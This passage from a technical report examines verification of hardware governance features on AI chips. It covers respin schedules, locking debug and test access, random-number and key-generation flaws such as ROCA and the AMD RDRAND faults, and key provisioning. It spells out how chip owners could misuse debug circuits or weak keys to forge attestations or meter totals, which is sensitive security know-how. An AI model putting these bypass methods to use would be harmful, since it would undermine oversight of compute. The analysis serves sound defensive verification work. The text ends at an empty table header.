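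The survey counts the spins between the start of a project and final production, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*, which covers the 2018 results. This doesn't show how many chips arrive broken, because a chip remade to improve its yield, as Blackwell was, would presumably count the same as one that never started. Some large chipmakers also plan for as many as four respins, according to Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

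Harry Foster, who leads the survey at Siemens, writes in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that several changes happened together, including more processors, more AI circuits and stricter security requirements, and that the data can't show which of them lowered the success rate. In his Semiconductor Engineering article *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, editor Brian Bailey blames pressure from AI, but he concedes in the comments that the survey identifies no cause.

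In Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster argues that difficult failures increasingly appear where hardware, firmware, power management and security meet, even when each part has passed its own tests. This is a concern for governance features, since a single location reply involves all four. Semiconductor Engineering reported that flaws in security features were already contributing to 10% of respins in the 2020 survey, when first-silicon success was much more common.

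### How much time the extra versions add

A rough calculation shows what these rates could mean for a schedule. Let p be the chance that the first spin is good enough, and q the chance for each later one. The expected number of spins is then

1 + (1 − p) / q

With p at 5% and q at 50%, this gives 1 + 0.95 / 0.5 = 2.9 spins, or 1.9 more than the minimum. If each extra spin takes four to six months, the project takes about 8 to 11 months longer than if the first version were good enough.

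The 5% comes from a survey, but the 50% and the range of four to six months are assumptions. The range looks reasonable when the steps are added up. On IBM's POWER8, explaining a difficult bug could take about three weeks. *Chat Debugging* estimates that remaking the chip takes up to two months, and getting the new version working and retesting it could easily take another month. That makes nearly four months before any time for the redesign. If the two months for remaking the chip were the whole delay, the extra spins would add less than four months in total.

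The table shows what happens when the success rates change.

| Success at first spin | Success at each later spin | Expected spins | Added months, at four to six per extra spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.9 | 8 to 11 |
| 5% | 70% | 2.4 | 5 to 8 |
| 5% | 30% | 4.2 | 13 to 19 |
| 14% | 50% | 2.7 | 7 to 10 |
| 32% | 50% | 2.4 | 5 to 8 |

The fall in first-silicon success affects the schedule less than the success rate of later spins does. Raising first-silicon success from 5% back to its 2020 level of 32% would save only two or three months, whereas lowering the success rate of later spins from 50% to 30% would add five to eight. A company planning a governance feature should therefore look up how often its own second and third spins have succeeded. The 2018 survey is slightly encouraging, because second-spin success had improved even as first-spin success had become rarer.

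The average also understates how many respins some projects need. With the original assumptions, about one in four needs at least three, which would take 12 to 18 months. A budget for four respins, like the one Schirrmeister describes, would be enough for about 94% of projects. But the formula treats every later spin as equally likely to succeed, and a team that keeps misunderstanding the same bug will do worse. A full schedule also has to include the security work that can't finish until the final stepping exists, which the formula leaves out.

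Most AI chips will probably need a respin for some other reason, so a correction to the governance feature can often go into the same manufacturing run at little extra cost, provided the team finds the bug in time. If secure boot first works six weeks after first power-on and the company sends its corrected design to the factory at ten weeks, the team has four weeks to find and explain the feature's bugs. Any bugs found later have to wait for another respin.

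The company might have to pay for a respin just to fix the governance feature. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to correct Blackwell, because a low yield costs money on every wafer. But a meter that occasionally reads low costs the manufacturer nothing, and its customers won't ask for a repair. Unless a rule or contract specifies in advance which bugs require a respin, the company will be tempted to list the bug as an erratum and ship the chip.

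## Closing debug and test access before chips ship

Once a company has settled on a final stepping, it must shut off the circuits its engineers used to find bugs. Those circuits can read a chip's memory and override its settings. If they still work when the chip is sold, the owner may be able to copy the attestation key or turn off the governance feature.

### What engineers need and what an owner could do with it

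Mishra and colleagues report that debug and test circuits take up 20% or more of some chips' area. The main kinds are these:

| Structure | What engineers use it for | What an owner could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan chains, which link the chip's small storage cells into long rows | Stopping the chip and reading out its internal state, originally to find manufacturing defects | Read a key while the signing circuit holds it, or load a false meter total |
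| JTAG port, a standard connection for test equipment | Halting a processor and inspecting its memory | Change firmware after secure boot has checked it |
| Trace buffer | Recording selected signals while the chip runs | Record secret data that passes along those signals |
| Override registers | Replacing normal settings, for example to bypass a faulty circuit | Switch off the meter, or speed up signing so that the chip seems closer |

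Some chips send debug data through an existing connection, such as a USB port, so debug access may be possible through a socket on the outside of the computer. Companies also leave much of the debug circuitry working after sale because they need it to diagnose and patch faults that customers report.

### Why correctness and security pull against each other

Ray, Yang and colleagues (2015) argue in *Correctness and security at odds* that making sure a chip works correctly conflicts with keeping it secure. Engineers can't test a real chip without circuits that let them observe and control it as it runs, but the same circuits make the chip easier to attack, sometimes in subtle ways. They conclude that a good compromise takes close collaboration between the security, validation, testing and architecture teams.

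This is difficult even for data that isn't secret, such as a meter's running total. Engineers can safely watch the total during tests, but the wire that carries it to the trace buffer may run through the block that holds the keys, where the security rules forbid outside observation. The team may not learn this until late in the design, when it finalizes the chip's layout. It then has to give up the signal or make an exception for it, and an exception can leave a flaw that nobody notices.

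Removing the debug circuits altogether would not solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues warn that testing could then become very slow or even impossible. Security testing would also suffer, because engineers can't detect most complex security flaws before manufacture, according to the University of Florida's *Design-for-Debug Architecture for Post-Silicon Security Validation*. A chip without debug access might therefore ship with more flaws.

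### Closing a chip in steps

Chipmakers usually start with debug and test access fully open and close it in stages, called life-cycle states. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source roots of trust, document their states in detail. Caliptra is designed for data-centre chips and reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle controller. Fuses record the state, so a chip cannot return to an earlier one.

The table combines OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* with the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025).

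| State | What OpenTitan permits | How Caliptra differs |
|---|---|---|
| RAW (new from the factory) and TEST_LOCKED (in transit) | Nothing except reading or changing the state | No important difference |
| TEST_UNLOCKED (factory testing) | Software, debugging, scan tests and direct access to stored data | No important difference |
| DEV (software development) | Software and debugging, but no scan tests | Has a MANUF state instead, used for installing keys; debugging Caliptra itself takes a further password |
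| PROD (normal use) | Software only | The holder of an approved key can reopen debugging temporarily |
| PROD_END (normal use, final) | Software only, and the chip can never enter RMA | Can't enter RMA either, but temporary debugging remains possible |
| RMA (returned for diagnosis) | Everything | Everything, but Caliptra clears its device secrets |
| SCRAP (discarded) | Nothing except reading the state | No important difference |

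A chip also treats any unrecognised combination of fuses as invalid and shuts down, so damaging the fuses should not open it.

In OpenTitan, a chip in the TEST_UNLOCKED state can't receive its root secrets, so a stolen test chip has no identity worth copying. The manufacturer must supply a password, called a token, to move a chip from TEST_UNLOCKED to the DEV, PROD or PROD_END state.

If a customer returns a faulty chip, the manufacturer supplies a different token that works only on that chip. The hardware erases the owner's software and data, confirms that they are gone, and then opens all debug and test access. The chip can never go back into production. OpenTitan also uses the life-cycle state to calculate the chip's keys, so an opened chip produces different keys and its attestations would fail verification.

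Caliptra adds a way to debug a production chip without moving it to RMA:

1. An engineer sets a pin on the chip before it starts, so software alone can't begin the process.
2. Caliptra erases its device secrets before it opens any debug connection.
3. The engineer requests a level of access, and the chip replies with its identity and a fresh random number.
4. The engineer returns two digital signatures on that reply, one of a kind designed to withstand quantum computers.
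5. The chip checks the signing keys against fingerprints held in its fuses, and then checks the signatures.
6. If they are valid, it signals the approved level, and the rest of the chip decides what to open.

OpenTitan's designers chose not to support temporary unlocking of production chips. They would have had to limit each session by time and number of restarts, and they considered the risk too great that an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it.

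The danger is greater when a governance feature's meter sits outside Caliptra. Erasing Caliptra's secrets protects the signing key, but an engineer with debug access could still change the meter's total. CHIPS Alliance describes the erasure as temporary in one passage and irreversible in another. If it is temporary, the chip could restart with its old identity and sign the false total. Caliptra signals the rest of the chip when debugging begins, so a designer can make the meter lock on that signal. The designer could also make each debug session burn a fuse, and include the number of burned fuses in every later attestation.

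A verifier also shouldn't assume that PROD_END means the same thing in both designs. On an OpenTitan chip, it permanently rules out debugging. The Caliptra specification allows temporary unlocking in that state, although *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, lists no such access. To be sure that a Caliptra chip can't be unlocked, the verifier would need evidence that its fuses contain no debug keys and that nobody can add any.

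### How access stayed open at Intel and Apple

The Management Engine is a small separate computer built into Intel's hardware. According to The Register's *Intel's management engine* (2017), it has full control of hardware and networking, independently of the operating system, and has been in most Intel processors since 2008. On 8 November 2017, Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he and a colleague had gained full JTAG access to it through USB. In *Inside Intel Management Engine*, Goryachy and Ermolov explain that they had found a flaw that let the engine run unsigned code, which could activate debugging. The debug lock therefore depended on the security of the engine's firmware.

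Intel (2017) published an advisory on this and related flaws on 20 November. The flaws affected products as far back as its first-generation Core processors. Intel warned that an attacker could impersonate the engine and so undermine attestation. It had corrected firmware ready within 12 days of the public announcement, but the researchers had already been working with Intel privately, so the repair took more than 12 days. Customers had to get the new firmware from their computer's manufacturer, and Intel planned no update for the oldest versions.

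Intel had disclosed a simpler failure that April. It had sold some of its small computers without properly locking a debug connection meant for diagnosing customer returns (Intel, 2017). Firmware Security's *INTEL-SA-00127* quotes another advisory about weak restrictions on the same kind of connection in several families of server processors.

In 2023 the security company Kaspersky investigated Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that had infected its researchers' iPhones. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) found that the attackers had bypassed a hardware memory protection by using undocumented registers in Apple's A12 to A16 chips. Apple's firmware never used these registers. The researchers guessed that Apple had intended them for debugging or factory testing, or had included them by mistake. They couldn't explain how the attackers had learned to use them.

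Apple blocked the registers in a 2023 software update, after Kaspersky had reported them. The A12 had gone on sale in 2018, so the registers had been open for nearly five years to anyone who knew about them. They accepted data only with a matching code. In January 2024 another researcher worked out that this was an ordinary error-correcting code rather than the secret password it resembled, so it had probably never been meant to restrict access. Larin and colleagues wrote that all secrets are eventually revealed.

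Life-cycle states might not have prevented this, because a lock protects only the circuits that designers connect to it. Before tape-out, the company should use the design files rather than the documentation to generate a list of every register and test connection, and record the state in which each one closes. It should then try all of them on a locked chip. A software block like Apple's is weaker against a chip's owner, who may control the software, unless the root of trust refuses to start the chip without the block.

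### Who should be able to reopen a chip

| Choice | Cost when a fault appears in the field | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure | Engineers see only the chip's outward behaviour and any logs it exports, and must reproduce the fault on another chip | Some faults never get an explanation |
| Unlocking by the vendor | Diagnosis can start when the chip arrives, but erasure may destroy evidence of the fault | Someone steals the vendor's keys, or a government or customer persuades the vendor to use them |
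| Unlocking by several parties together | Every diagnosis waits for all the approvals | One party refuses or loses its key |

In commercial practice, the manufacturer normally unlocks the chip, which works well when it and the customer both want the chip repaired. When the verifier and the prover are rivals, both have reason to object to this arrangement. The verifier may suspect that the manufacturer will unlock chips for a valued customer, and the prover may suspect that the manufacturer's government will use the same access to spy on it or disable its chips.

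Requiring the prover, the verifier and the manufacturer to all approve each unlock would address both suspicions, but neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra documents such an arrangement. Caliptra has room for eight debug keys by default, but each opens its own level of access, so one key holder can unlock that level alone. A chip that required several signatures would need different boot code, which the company would have to write and test before tape-out. The parties could instead produce one signature jointly, without changing the chip.

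Permanent closure is the easiest choice for a rival to trust, but it can make faults harder to diagnose, depending on their kind. If the fault is in the design, every chip of that stepping has it, and engineers can look for it on a few identical chips kept open in a supervised laboratory. A rare manufacturing defect will probably be absent from those few chips, so the company would have to replace the faulty chip without learning what went wrong. That may be acceptable for a chip that crashes, but it is awkward when a chip stops and the two sides disagree about whether the owner tampered with it. A permanently closed chip should therefore export a signed log of why it stopped, which engineers can read without debug access.

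Permanently closing debug and test access, with a small supervised reserve, seems the best choice for chips that a rival must rely on. Letting the vendor unlock access is more reasonable for a pilot, when faults are common and nobody yet depends on the result.

### How a late bug keeps the access open

Closing debug access removes the tools engineers need to explain remaining bugs, so a team with an unexplained failure will want to delay it. If the failure appeared just before launch, the company could ship on time with the access open and finish the diagnosis on customers' machines, perhaps promising to close the access later with an update. But an owner who wanted to cheat would decline the update, and the company can't burn the fuses that would close the access once the chips have shipped.

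Another shortcut is to close debug access with a firmware setting. This is quick and reversible, but it failed to keep outsiders out of Intel's small computers.

Closing debug and test access can also bring back bugs that engineers had worked around. A workaround that depends on an override register stops working when that register closes. A rushed schedule may leave no time to repeat the tests on locked chips.

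To reduce the pressure, the company can lock a few dozen samples of each stepping as soon as secure boot works and test them alongside the open ones. This costs little more than the samples themselves, which engineers can no longer debug normally. The company has to repeat the check on every new stepping because a respin often adds or moves debug circuits. It also has to track the open samples and destroy them when the work ends, because an opponent could use one to study the feature.

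### Checking the locks by sampling

OpenTitan and Caliptra both let anyone with physical access to a chip read its life-cycle state, even after the chip has been scrapped. An inspector can read the state, try the debug and scan connections to confirm that they are blocked, and check that the chip's attestation reports the same state. Checking every chip this way would be slow, but a random sample can show that few have open debug or scan access.

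The 3/n rule for location replies also applies here. If 300 randomly chosen chips are all locked, we can be 95% confident that the share of open chips is below about 1%.

The next table gives the sample sizes for a fleet of 100,000 chips, corrected for the fleet's limited size. The inspection times assume five minutes per chip.

| Open chips in the fleet | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one | Inspector's hours |
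|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 25 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 250 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 7,900 |

Sampling works well for catching a factory mistake or large-scale cheating, but it is nearly useless for finding a handful of opened chips. An owner can't train a large AI model on ten opened chips, but ten could be enough to learn a secret that all the chips share. For chips outside the sample, the verifier has to rely on each chip's own attestation of its state.

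The prover must hand over a complete list of serial numbers before the verifier picks the sample. Otherwise, the prover could leave open chips off the list. The verifier should also spread the sample across production batches, because factory mistakes tend to affect a whole batch. If the fleet came from 200 batches of 500 chips and the factory failed to lock one batch, a purely random sample of 300 chips would miss that batch 22% of the time. Testing one chip from each batch would take only 200 checks and would be certain to find it. If any sampled chip is open, the verifier should check the rest of its batch and ask the factory for its records before accepting more chips from the same production line.

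## Checking the on-chip random number generator and key generation

Closing debug access stops a chip's owner from reading its private key, but the owner may still be able to guess the key if the on-chip random number generator used to create it is faulty. This small circuit is hard to test because a broken generator can still produce numbers that look random.

### What an owner gains by guessing

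An owner who works out a chip's private key can use any computer to sign false location replies and meter totals, and the signatures would be valid. Extracting the key from a well-built chip takes laboratory equipment, but an owner may be able to work out a weak key from the chip's public key alone, which anyone can read from its certificate.

Challenges, such as the random number in a location request, have to be unpredictable too, so the verifier's server needs a good generator. Some chips issue challenges themselves. A Caliptra chip sends one before it lets an engineer re-enable debugging, and if that number repeated, someone could reuse an old approval.

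Signing is the least obvious way a flawed random number generator can expose a private key. ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves, needs a new secret number, called a nonce, for every signature. If some bits of the nonces are predictable, anyone who collects enough signatures can calculate the private key. A chip that answers one location request an hour produces 8,760 signatures a year, and all of them cross the owner's network.

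### From noise to random numbers

The generator starts with a noise source, an unpredictable physical process. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013) explains that electrical noise in a diode works well, but that combining analogue and digital circuits on one chip is expensive. Designers therefore often use ring oscillators, loops of logic gates that switch back and forth at slightly irregular speeds. These are easy to get wrong because the manufacturing process can reduce the irregularity, and interference between neighbouring circuits can synchronise the oscillators.

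A digitiser measures the noise at intervals and turns it into bits, called raw samples. If it measures too often, each bit partly depends on the one before.

Health tests check the raw samples while the chip is running. The simplest test raises an alarm when the same value repeats too many times, for example 41 times in a row. A healthy source will almost never do this, but 100,000 chips that each take a million one-bit samples a second would together raise about 4,000 false alarms a day. The chip should therefore test again before it stops operating.

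Conditioning then compresses the raw samples, usually with a hash function, into a shorter string with less bias. This string becomes the seed of a deterministic generator, which expands it into as many numbers as the chip needs. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate every number the generator produces until the next reseeding.

The quantity to measure is min-entropy. If an attacker's best single guess at a value is right with probability p, the value has

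H = −log₂(p)

bits of min-entropy. A raw bit that is 1 three-quarters of the time has 0.415 bits, so a chip needs at least 617 such bits to make a full-strength 256-bit seed, and more if the bits depend on each other.

Shannon entropy, which is an average, would be a misleading measure of how hard the keys are to guess. If a generator works perfectly half the time and returns zero the other half, its 256-bit keys have about 129 bits of Shannon entropy, which sounds safe. But their min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who guesses zero is right for about half of the chips.

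### Why testing the output proves little

If the noise source fails and outputs only zeros, the deterministic generator keeps running on a seed that an attacker can work out, and its output still passes every standard statistical test. A hash of 1, followed by a hash of 2 and so on, would also pass.

This problem came up when Price (2025), in *x86/amd*, told Linux developers that one of the random number instructions on some AMD processors was faulty. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains Linux's own generator, wondered about a second instruction that appeared to work. Because its output passes through a deterministic generator, he wrote, "we probably wouldn't notice" if part of that generator's key were fixed zeros.

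Testers therefore have to examine the raw samples. The usual guide is SP 800-90B from the US standards agency NIST, titled *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sonmez, Barker and colleagues, 2018). It sets requirements for noise sources and for the tests that validate them. Companion documents cover the deterministic generator and how to combine it with an entropy source.

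Slides by Kelsey, a co-author of the document, list the data that its second draft requires a company to collect. The company records a million successive raw samples. It also restarts the device 1,000 times and records 1,000 samples after each restart. If the design uses a conditioning method that NIST has not vetted, the company also collects a million conditioned outputs.

Restarting the chip repeatedly can reveal a source that begins almost the same way each time the power comes on. One long run would miss this fault because the samples might still vary for hours. When the samples from each restart fill one row of a grid, the fault appears as repetition down the columns, even though every row looks random. It is especially serious for a chip that creates its key just after its first power-on, because the key could be predictable.

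*NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments*, from the testing company UL, argues that the check on the restart data wrongly fails some working entropy sources much more often than NIST intended, and that other requirements rule out almost all commercial sources. A company should allow time to dispute a failed result or repeat the test.

The company also has to plan how it will access the raw samples. Kelsey says a device should ideally have a defined way to reach them; otherwise the company must explain why its method of collecting them doesn't change the source's behaviour. On a chip with a governance feature, designers have to add this access path before tape-out and make sure it is disabled along with the rest of the debug access.

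### Why this takes real chips and time

Logic simulation contains no physical noise, so before manufacture engineers usually replace the noise source with a software stand-in. They take their first real measurements of the source on first silicon.

Those measurements need to cover the conditions that an owner can create. The owner controls the cooling and the power supply, and both temperature and supply voltage affect an oscillator's speed and noise. At some settings, the oscillator may synchronize with a nearby clock. Heavy computing elsewhere on the chip also disturbs the supply, so testers should repeat the measurements with the arithmetic units fully loaded.

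Much of this work can run in parallel. If one restart takes ten seconds, 1,000 restarts take just under three hours. Repeating that on 20 chips at every combination of five temperatures and three voltages would take about five weeks on one test bench, or less than four days on ten.

Ageing tests are harder to speed up. Transistors slow down over years of use, so a noise source that was barely good enough when new may later fall short. Chip companies commonly simulate ageing by running samples hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and adding test benches doesn't shorten this. Engineers often switch on the security functions late in bring-up, so the six weeks may also start late. A respin that moves the noise source or changes the wiring around it is a reason to measure the source again and perhaps to repeat the ageing test.

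### ROCA: good randomness, bad keys

A chip can generate weak keys even if its noise source is sound. The best-known example is ROCA, a flaw in a software library from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips.

An RSA key contains two large secret primes, p and q, and anyone who can recover them from their public product, N, has the private key. To find a prime, software usually tries random numbers until one turns out to be prime, which is slow on a small chip. As Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, discovered, Infineon's library took a shortcut, most likely to save time. All its primes had the form

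p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed number, which for 2,048-bit keys is the product of the first 126 primes, and only k and a are random. None of those 126 primes can divide a number of this form, so the library spent less time testing candidates with small prime factors.

This structure reduced the primes' entropy, because M is nearly as large as p and leaves little room for k. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 bits of entropy. In a 2,048-bit key, each 1,024-bit prime has about 309 bits of entropy. That is too many to guess directly, but the known structure let the researchers use a method that reconstructs a prime from partial knowledge of it.

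They estimated the following worst cases. On average, breaking a key takes half as much.

| Key length in bits | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computing |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | $8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

The work divides easily among many computers, so 1,000 cores could break any of the 2,048-bit keys in about seven weeks. At the average rental cost, breaking the keys of 10,000 chips would cost about $200 million. An opponent who already owned enough computers would pay only for electricity, which Nemec and colleagues put at up to $944 a key. At the average electricity cost, breaking all 10,000 keys would cost under $5 million. The owner of a large AI data centre could plausibly be such an opponent.

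Products with this library held security certificates under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria at level EAL5+. Nemec and colleagues say that Infineon supplied the library without its source code even for certification. The library had used the shortcut since 2012 at the latest, and the researchers reported the flaw in February 2017. They had no access to the source code either, but noticed that keys from Infineon's chips left unevenly distributed remainders when divided by small primes.

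Nemec and colleagues examined 41 laptop models with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that signs statements about a computer's software (attestations), and found that 10 produced weak keys because of the flaw. An attacker who broke such a key could forge attestations.

In Estonia, 55% of a random sample of about 130,000 citizens had identity cards with weak keys. The researchers published the flaw in mid-October 2017. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the Estonian authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November and gave them new certificates in a nationwide programme. Officials had found no sign of identity theft.

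Nemec and colleagues warned that many devices stored the library in read-only memory, where it could never be fixed. Dark Reading's *Factorization bug exposes millions of crypto keys to ROCA exploit* reported that Infineon had developed firmware updates and that the affected vendors had issued updates or advice. Updating the firmware doesn't strengthen existing keys, so owners also had to create new ones.

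SP 800-90B's tests would not have caught the ROCA flaw, because it was not in the noise source. A company can look for such flaws by generating a few hundred thousand keys on unlocked samples and checking the private numbers for patterns. It can also avoid RSA and use elliptic-curve keys instead. An elliptic-curve private key is essentially one random number, so there is no search for primes to speed up. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017) confirms that ROCA did not affect the elliptic-curve keys on its devices.

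### A stuck noise source in Taiwan

The noise source failed in some of Taiwan's citizen smartcards, which people use to file taxes and deal with the government online. In March 2012, Bernstein and colleagues downloaded about three million of the cards' certificates and looked for RSA keys that shared a prime. The computation took 45 minutes on one desktop processor and broke 103 keys. One prime, which appeared 46 times, was what a card would produce if its generator returned only zeros and the software then set the top two bits to 1. Other primes were short repeated patterns. By searching for similar patterns, the researchers broke another 81 keys that shared no primes, for a total of 184.

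The chip had health tests that should have caught failures this extreme, but the authorities estimated that about 10,000 cards were issued with those tests switched off. The cards also did no conditioning of the generator's raw output. The chip and the card both had security certificates, but the card's certificate covered only a mode with the tests on, and nothing stopped the card from running in another mode.

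When the researchers reported the first 103 keys in April 2012, the authorities cancelled only those certificates and replaced only those cards. Bernstein and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because one repeated prime shows that the generator is broken, so every key from the same hardware is suspect. After the researchers sent a longer list in June 2013, the authorities began tracing the whole batch through 408 registration offices.

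### Leftover test data in the YubiKey

Yubico makes small security keys that people plug into a computer to log in. In 2019 it found that one series, the YubiKey FIPS, used partly predictable numbers just after power-on. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) traces this to the device's start-up self-tests, which left known data in the memory that held its random numbers. The first operations after power-on used up that data, and later ones were normal.

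Up to 80 of the 256 bits in an ECDSA nonce were therefore fixed, so someone with several such signatures could recover the private key. One kind of login challenge could be entirely predictable. Yubico discovered the fault itself in mid-March, had corrected firmware ready by 30 April and replaced customers' devices. NIST's record for *Certificate #3204* shows that the product's certificate is no longer valid.

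The noise source was healthy here too, so restart tests on raw samples would have missed the fault. Testers should also save the first numbers that reach the signing software after each of the 1,000 restarts. The fault would be easy to see in those numbers because 80 bits would be the same every time.

### AMD's faulty instructions

AMD's processors provide random numbers through two instructions. RDRAND returns output from a deterministic generator, and RDSEED supplies fresh randomness for seeding other generators. Each sets a flag to show whether it succeeded. Several faults have affected these instructions.

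| Processors | Fault | How it showed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older families 15h and 16h | RDRAND could fail after the computer woke from sleep, because start-up firmware skipped a step | Users were reporting it by 2014 | In August 2019, AMD proposed a Linux patch that hid the instruction from programs |
| Ryzen 3000 | RDRAND always returned the same number, all ones, with the success flag set | Some Linux systems wouldn't start, and neither would the game *Destiny 2* | AMD issued new microcode in July 2019, which motherboard makers passed on over the following weeks |
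| Zen 5 | The 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED returned zero far too often, with the success flag set | A stress test in October 2025 | AMD released updates between late October and late December 2025 |

The first fault went unpatched for at least five years. Lendacky (2019), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, attributes it to the firmware that computer makers install, so AMD couldn't correct it alone. People noticed the second within about a week of the product's launch, according to Engadget's *AMD Ryzen 3000 systems need a BIOS fix for Linux*, because it was constant and stopped popular software from working. AMD released a fix quickly, but Weimer (2019), in *0xFFFFFFFF is the loneliest number that you'll ever do*, quotes a complaint that Asus had issued later updates without it.

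The Zen 5 fault was more subtle. Price found it by calling RDSEED on every core while other programs kept about 90% of the memory busy. Under that load, over 10% of the results marked as successful were zero. If the failures were independent, a program that built a 256-bit key from eight of these 32-bit results would produce an all-zero key about once in 100 million attempts, so the key would have less than 27 bits of min-entropy. Donenfeld judged that Linux itself was safe because it collects far more random data than it needs.

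AMD (2025) confirmed the fault and advised developers to use the 64-bit form, which worked correctly, or to treat a result of zero as a failure. Zen 5 processors had been on sale since August 2024, so the fault had gone unreported for more than a year.

Safonov (2026), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, reported a similar problem in an older embedded processor, whose RDRAND instruction returned only zeros. Linux detected the fault at start-up and stopped using the instruction, but some other programs kept calling it. On a chip with a governance feature, the hardware should block the generator's output when a health test fails, because the owner may control the software that would otherwise check it.

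### What comparing a fleet's public keys can reveal

A verifier who holds the certificates for a whole fleet can look for chips with the same key. For n chips whose keys have b bits of effective entropy, the expected number of matching pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2ᵇ⁺¹

With one million chips and 32 bits, this gives about 116 pairs. The table extends the calculation and adds the time an attacker would need to try every possible key, assuming a billion tries per second.

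| Effective entropy | Expected matching pairs among a million chips | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 116 | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | 0.45 | 18 minutes |
| 48 bits | 0.002 | 3 days |
| 64 bits | 0.00000003 | 585 years |
| 128 bits | Effectively none | 10²² years |

Comparing keys across chips takes little work and catches severe failures, such as a stuck noise source or a factory that copies one key into many chips. But it stops working at about 40 bits, which is far too few for a key to be safe. A fleet with 48-bit keys would almost certainly show no matches, although an attacker could find every key in three days. A small pilot reveals even less, since 1,000 chips with 32-bit keys would probably show no matches.

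For RSA keys, the verifier should look for shared primes as well as identical keys, because two different public keys can share a prime. It can also run the published ROCA check, which identifies an affected key in microseconds, though attackers can use the check just as easily to choose targets. Nemec and colleagues found no errors when they tried it on three million weak keys and a million sound ones.

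Comparing public keys will miss some weak keys. Bernstein and colleagues point out that if the Taiwanese cards had put a serial number at the start of each prime, no two cards would have shared a prime, yet an attacker could still have predicted the primes. The comparison also can't detect predictable nonces like the YubiKey's, or show whether a manufacturer kept a copy of every private key.

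## Installing device identities and protecting signing keys

A private key that nobody can guess is useful to a verifier only if it belongs to a real chip running genuine firmware. The manufacturer vouches for both with digital signatures, so anyone who gets its signing keys can undermine every chip at once.

### One chip's secret and the keys that sign for all chips

Each chip has its own device secret, from which it calculates the private key that signs its location replies and meter totals. An owner who extracts one chip's device secret can impersonate only that chip.

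The manufacturer holds two far more valuable keys. It uses its certificate key to sign the certificates that link a public key to a genuine chip, and anyone who stole this key could pass off an ordinary computer as an AI chip. It uses its firmware key to sign the software that the root of trust will run. A treaty might add another key, which the parties would use to approve firmware or issue licences.

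A stolen firmware-signing key weakens some governance features more than others. An owner with the stolen key could run altered firmware, but the chip's attestation would still reveal the change if the boot code hashes the firmware before starting it, as on Caliptra. An expiring licence lacks this protection if only the chip checks it, because altered firmware can skip the check.

### Provisioning a chip step by step

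CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* and OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describe similar procedures. On a Caliptra chip, provisioning goes roughly as follows:

1. A test machine unlocks the blank chip, checks its circuits and writes the passwords that control later changes of life-cycle state.
2. The machine moves the chip to the MANUF state and burns in the fingerprints of the keys that may sign its firmware.
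3. The chip draws a 512-bit device secret from its own random number generator, and the secret goes into fuses in scrambled form.
4. The chip calculates its private key and sends out a certificate request. The request contains the matching public key and a code showing that a genuine chip made it.
5. The test machine passes the request to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without releasing it. The HSM checks the code and signs the certificate.
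6. The factory records the chip's serial number, test results and certificate. OpenTitan's procedure also sends the certificate to an online registry, which later lists any that the manufacturer has revoked.
7. The test machine locks the chip by moving it to the PROD or PROD_END state.

Both designs also let the factory create the device secret outside the chip and inject it. This protects against a faulty generator on the chip, but someone could keep a copy of the secret. They could also put the same secret into several chips, as CHIPS Alliance warns in its base specification for Caliptra (2025). For a governance feature, creating the secret on the chip is better, provided the generator has passed its tests, because the manufacturer then has no list of secrets to lose or give to a favoured customer.

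The process is most vulnerable just before the HSM signs, because the chip doesn't yet have an identity to prove. OpenTitan checks chips at this point using a secret they share with the HSM. Its design doesn't depend on the wafer factory or the company that packages and tests the chips to keep secrets, but it does assume that the two won't collude to defeat this check. That assumption is reasonable for most commercial chips. However, a prover that makes its own chips may control both companies, so the verifier would want inspectors present when the HSM signs.

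Who signs the certificate also matters. Trippel and colleagues describe three arrangements for Caliptra. A company that designs chips for its own use signs its own certificates, a customer who orders custom chips signs the certificates when the chips arrive, and a vendor selling on the open market signs them before delivery. Only the third arrangement suits a governance feature without changes, because in the other two the prover signs the certificates for its own chips.

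Caliptra's factory certificate is valid until the year 9999, so it won't expire and lock out a working chip, but nobody can renew it. If the device secret leaks, that identity is permanently compromised. As a partial remedy, the owner can burn new random data into the chip after delivery, which gives it a second identity that a thief with only the factory secret can't calculate. CHIPS Alliance designed this to protect owners, but an owner who wanted to cheat could cooperate with the thief. An inspector would therefore have to watch the new identity being created and record its public key.

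### How companies have lost control of their keys

The table compares four failures. Its figures come from Binarly's *PKfail* (2024); Matrosov and Pagani's *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025); HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*; and Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

| Failure | Cause | What it affected | Exposure | Repair |
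|---|---|---|---|---|
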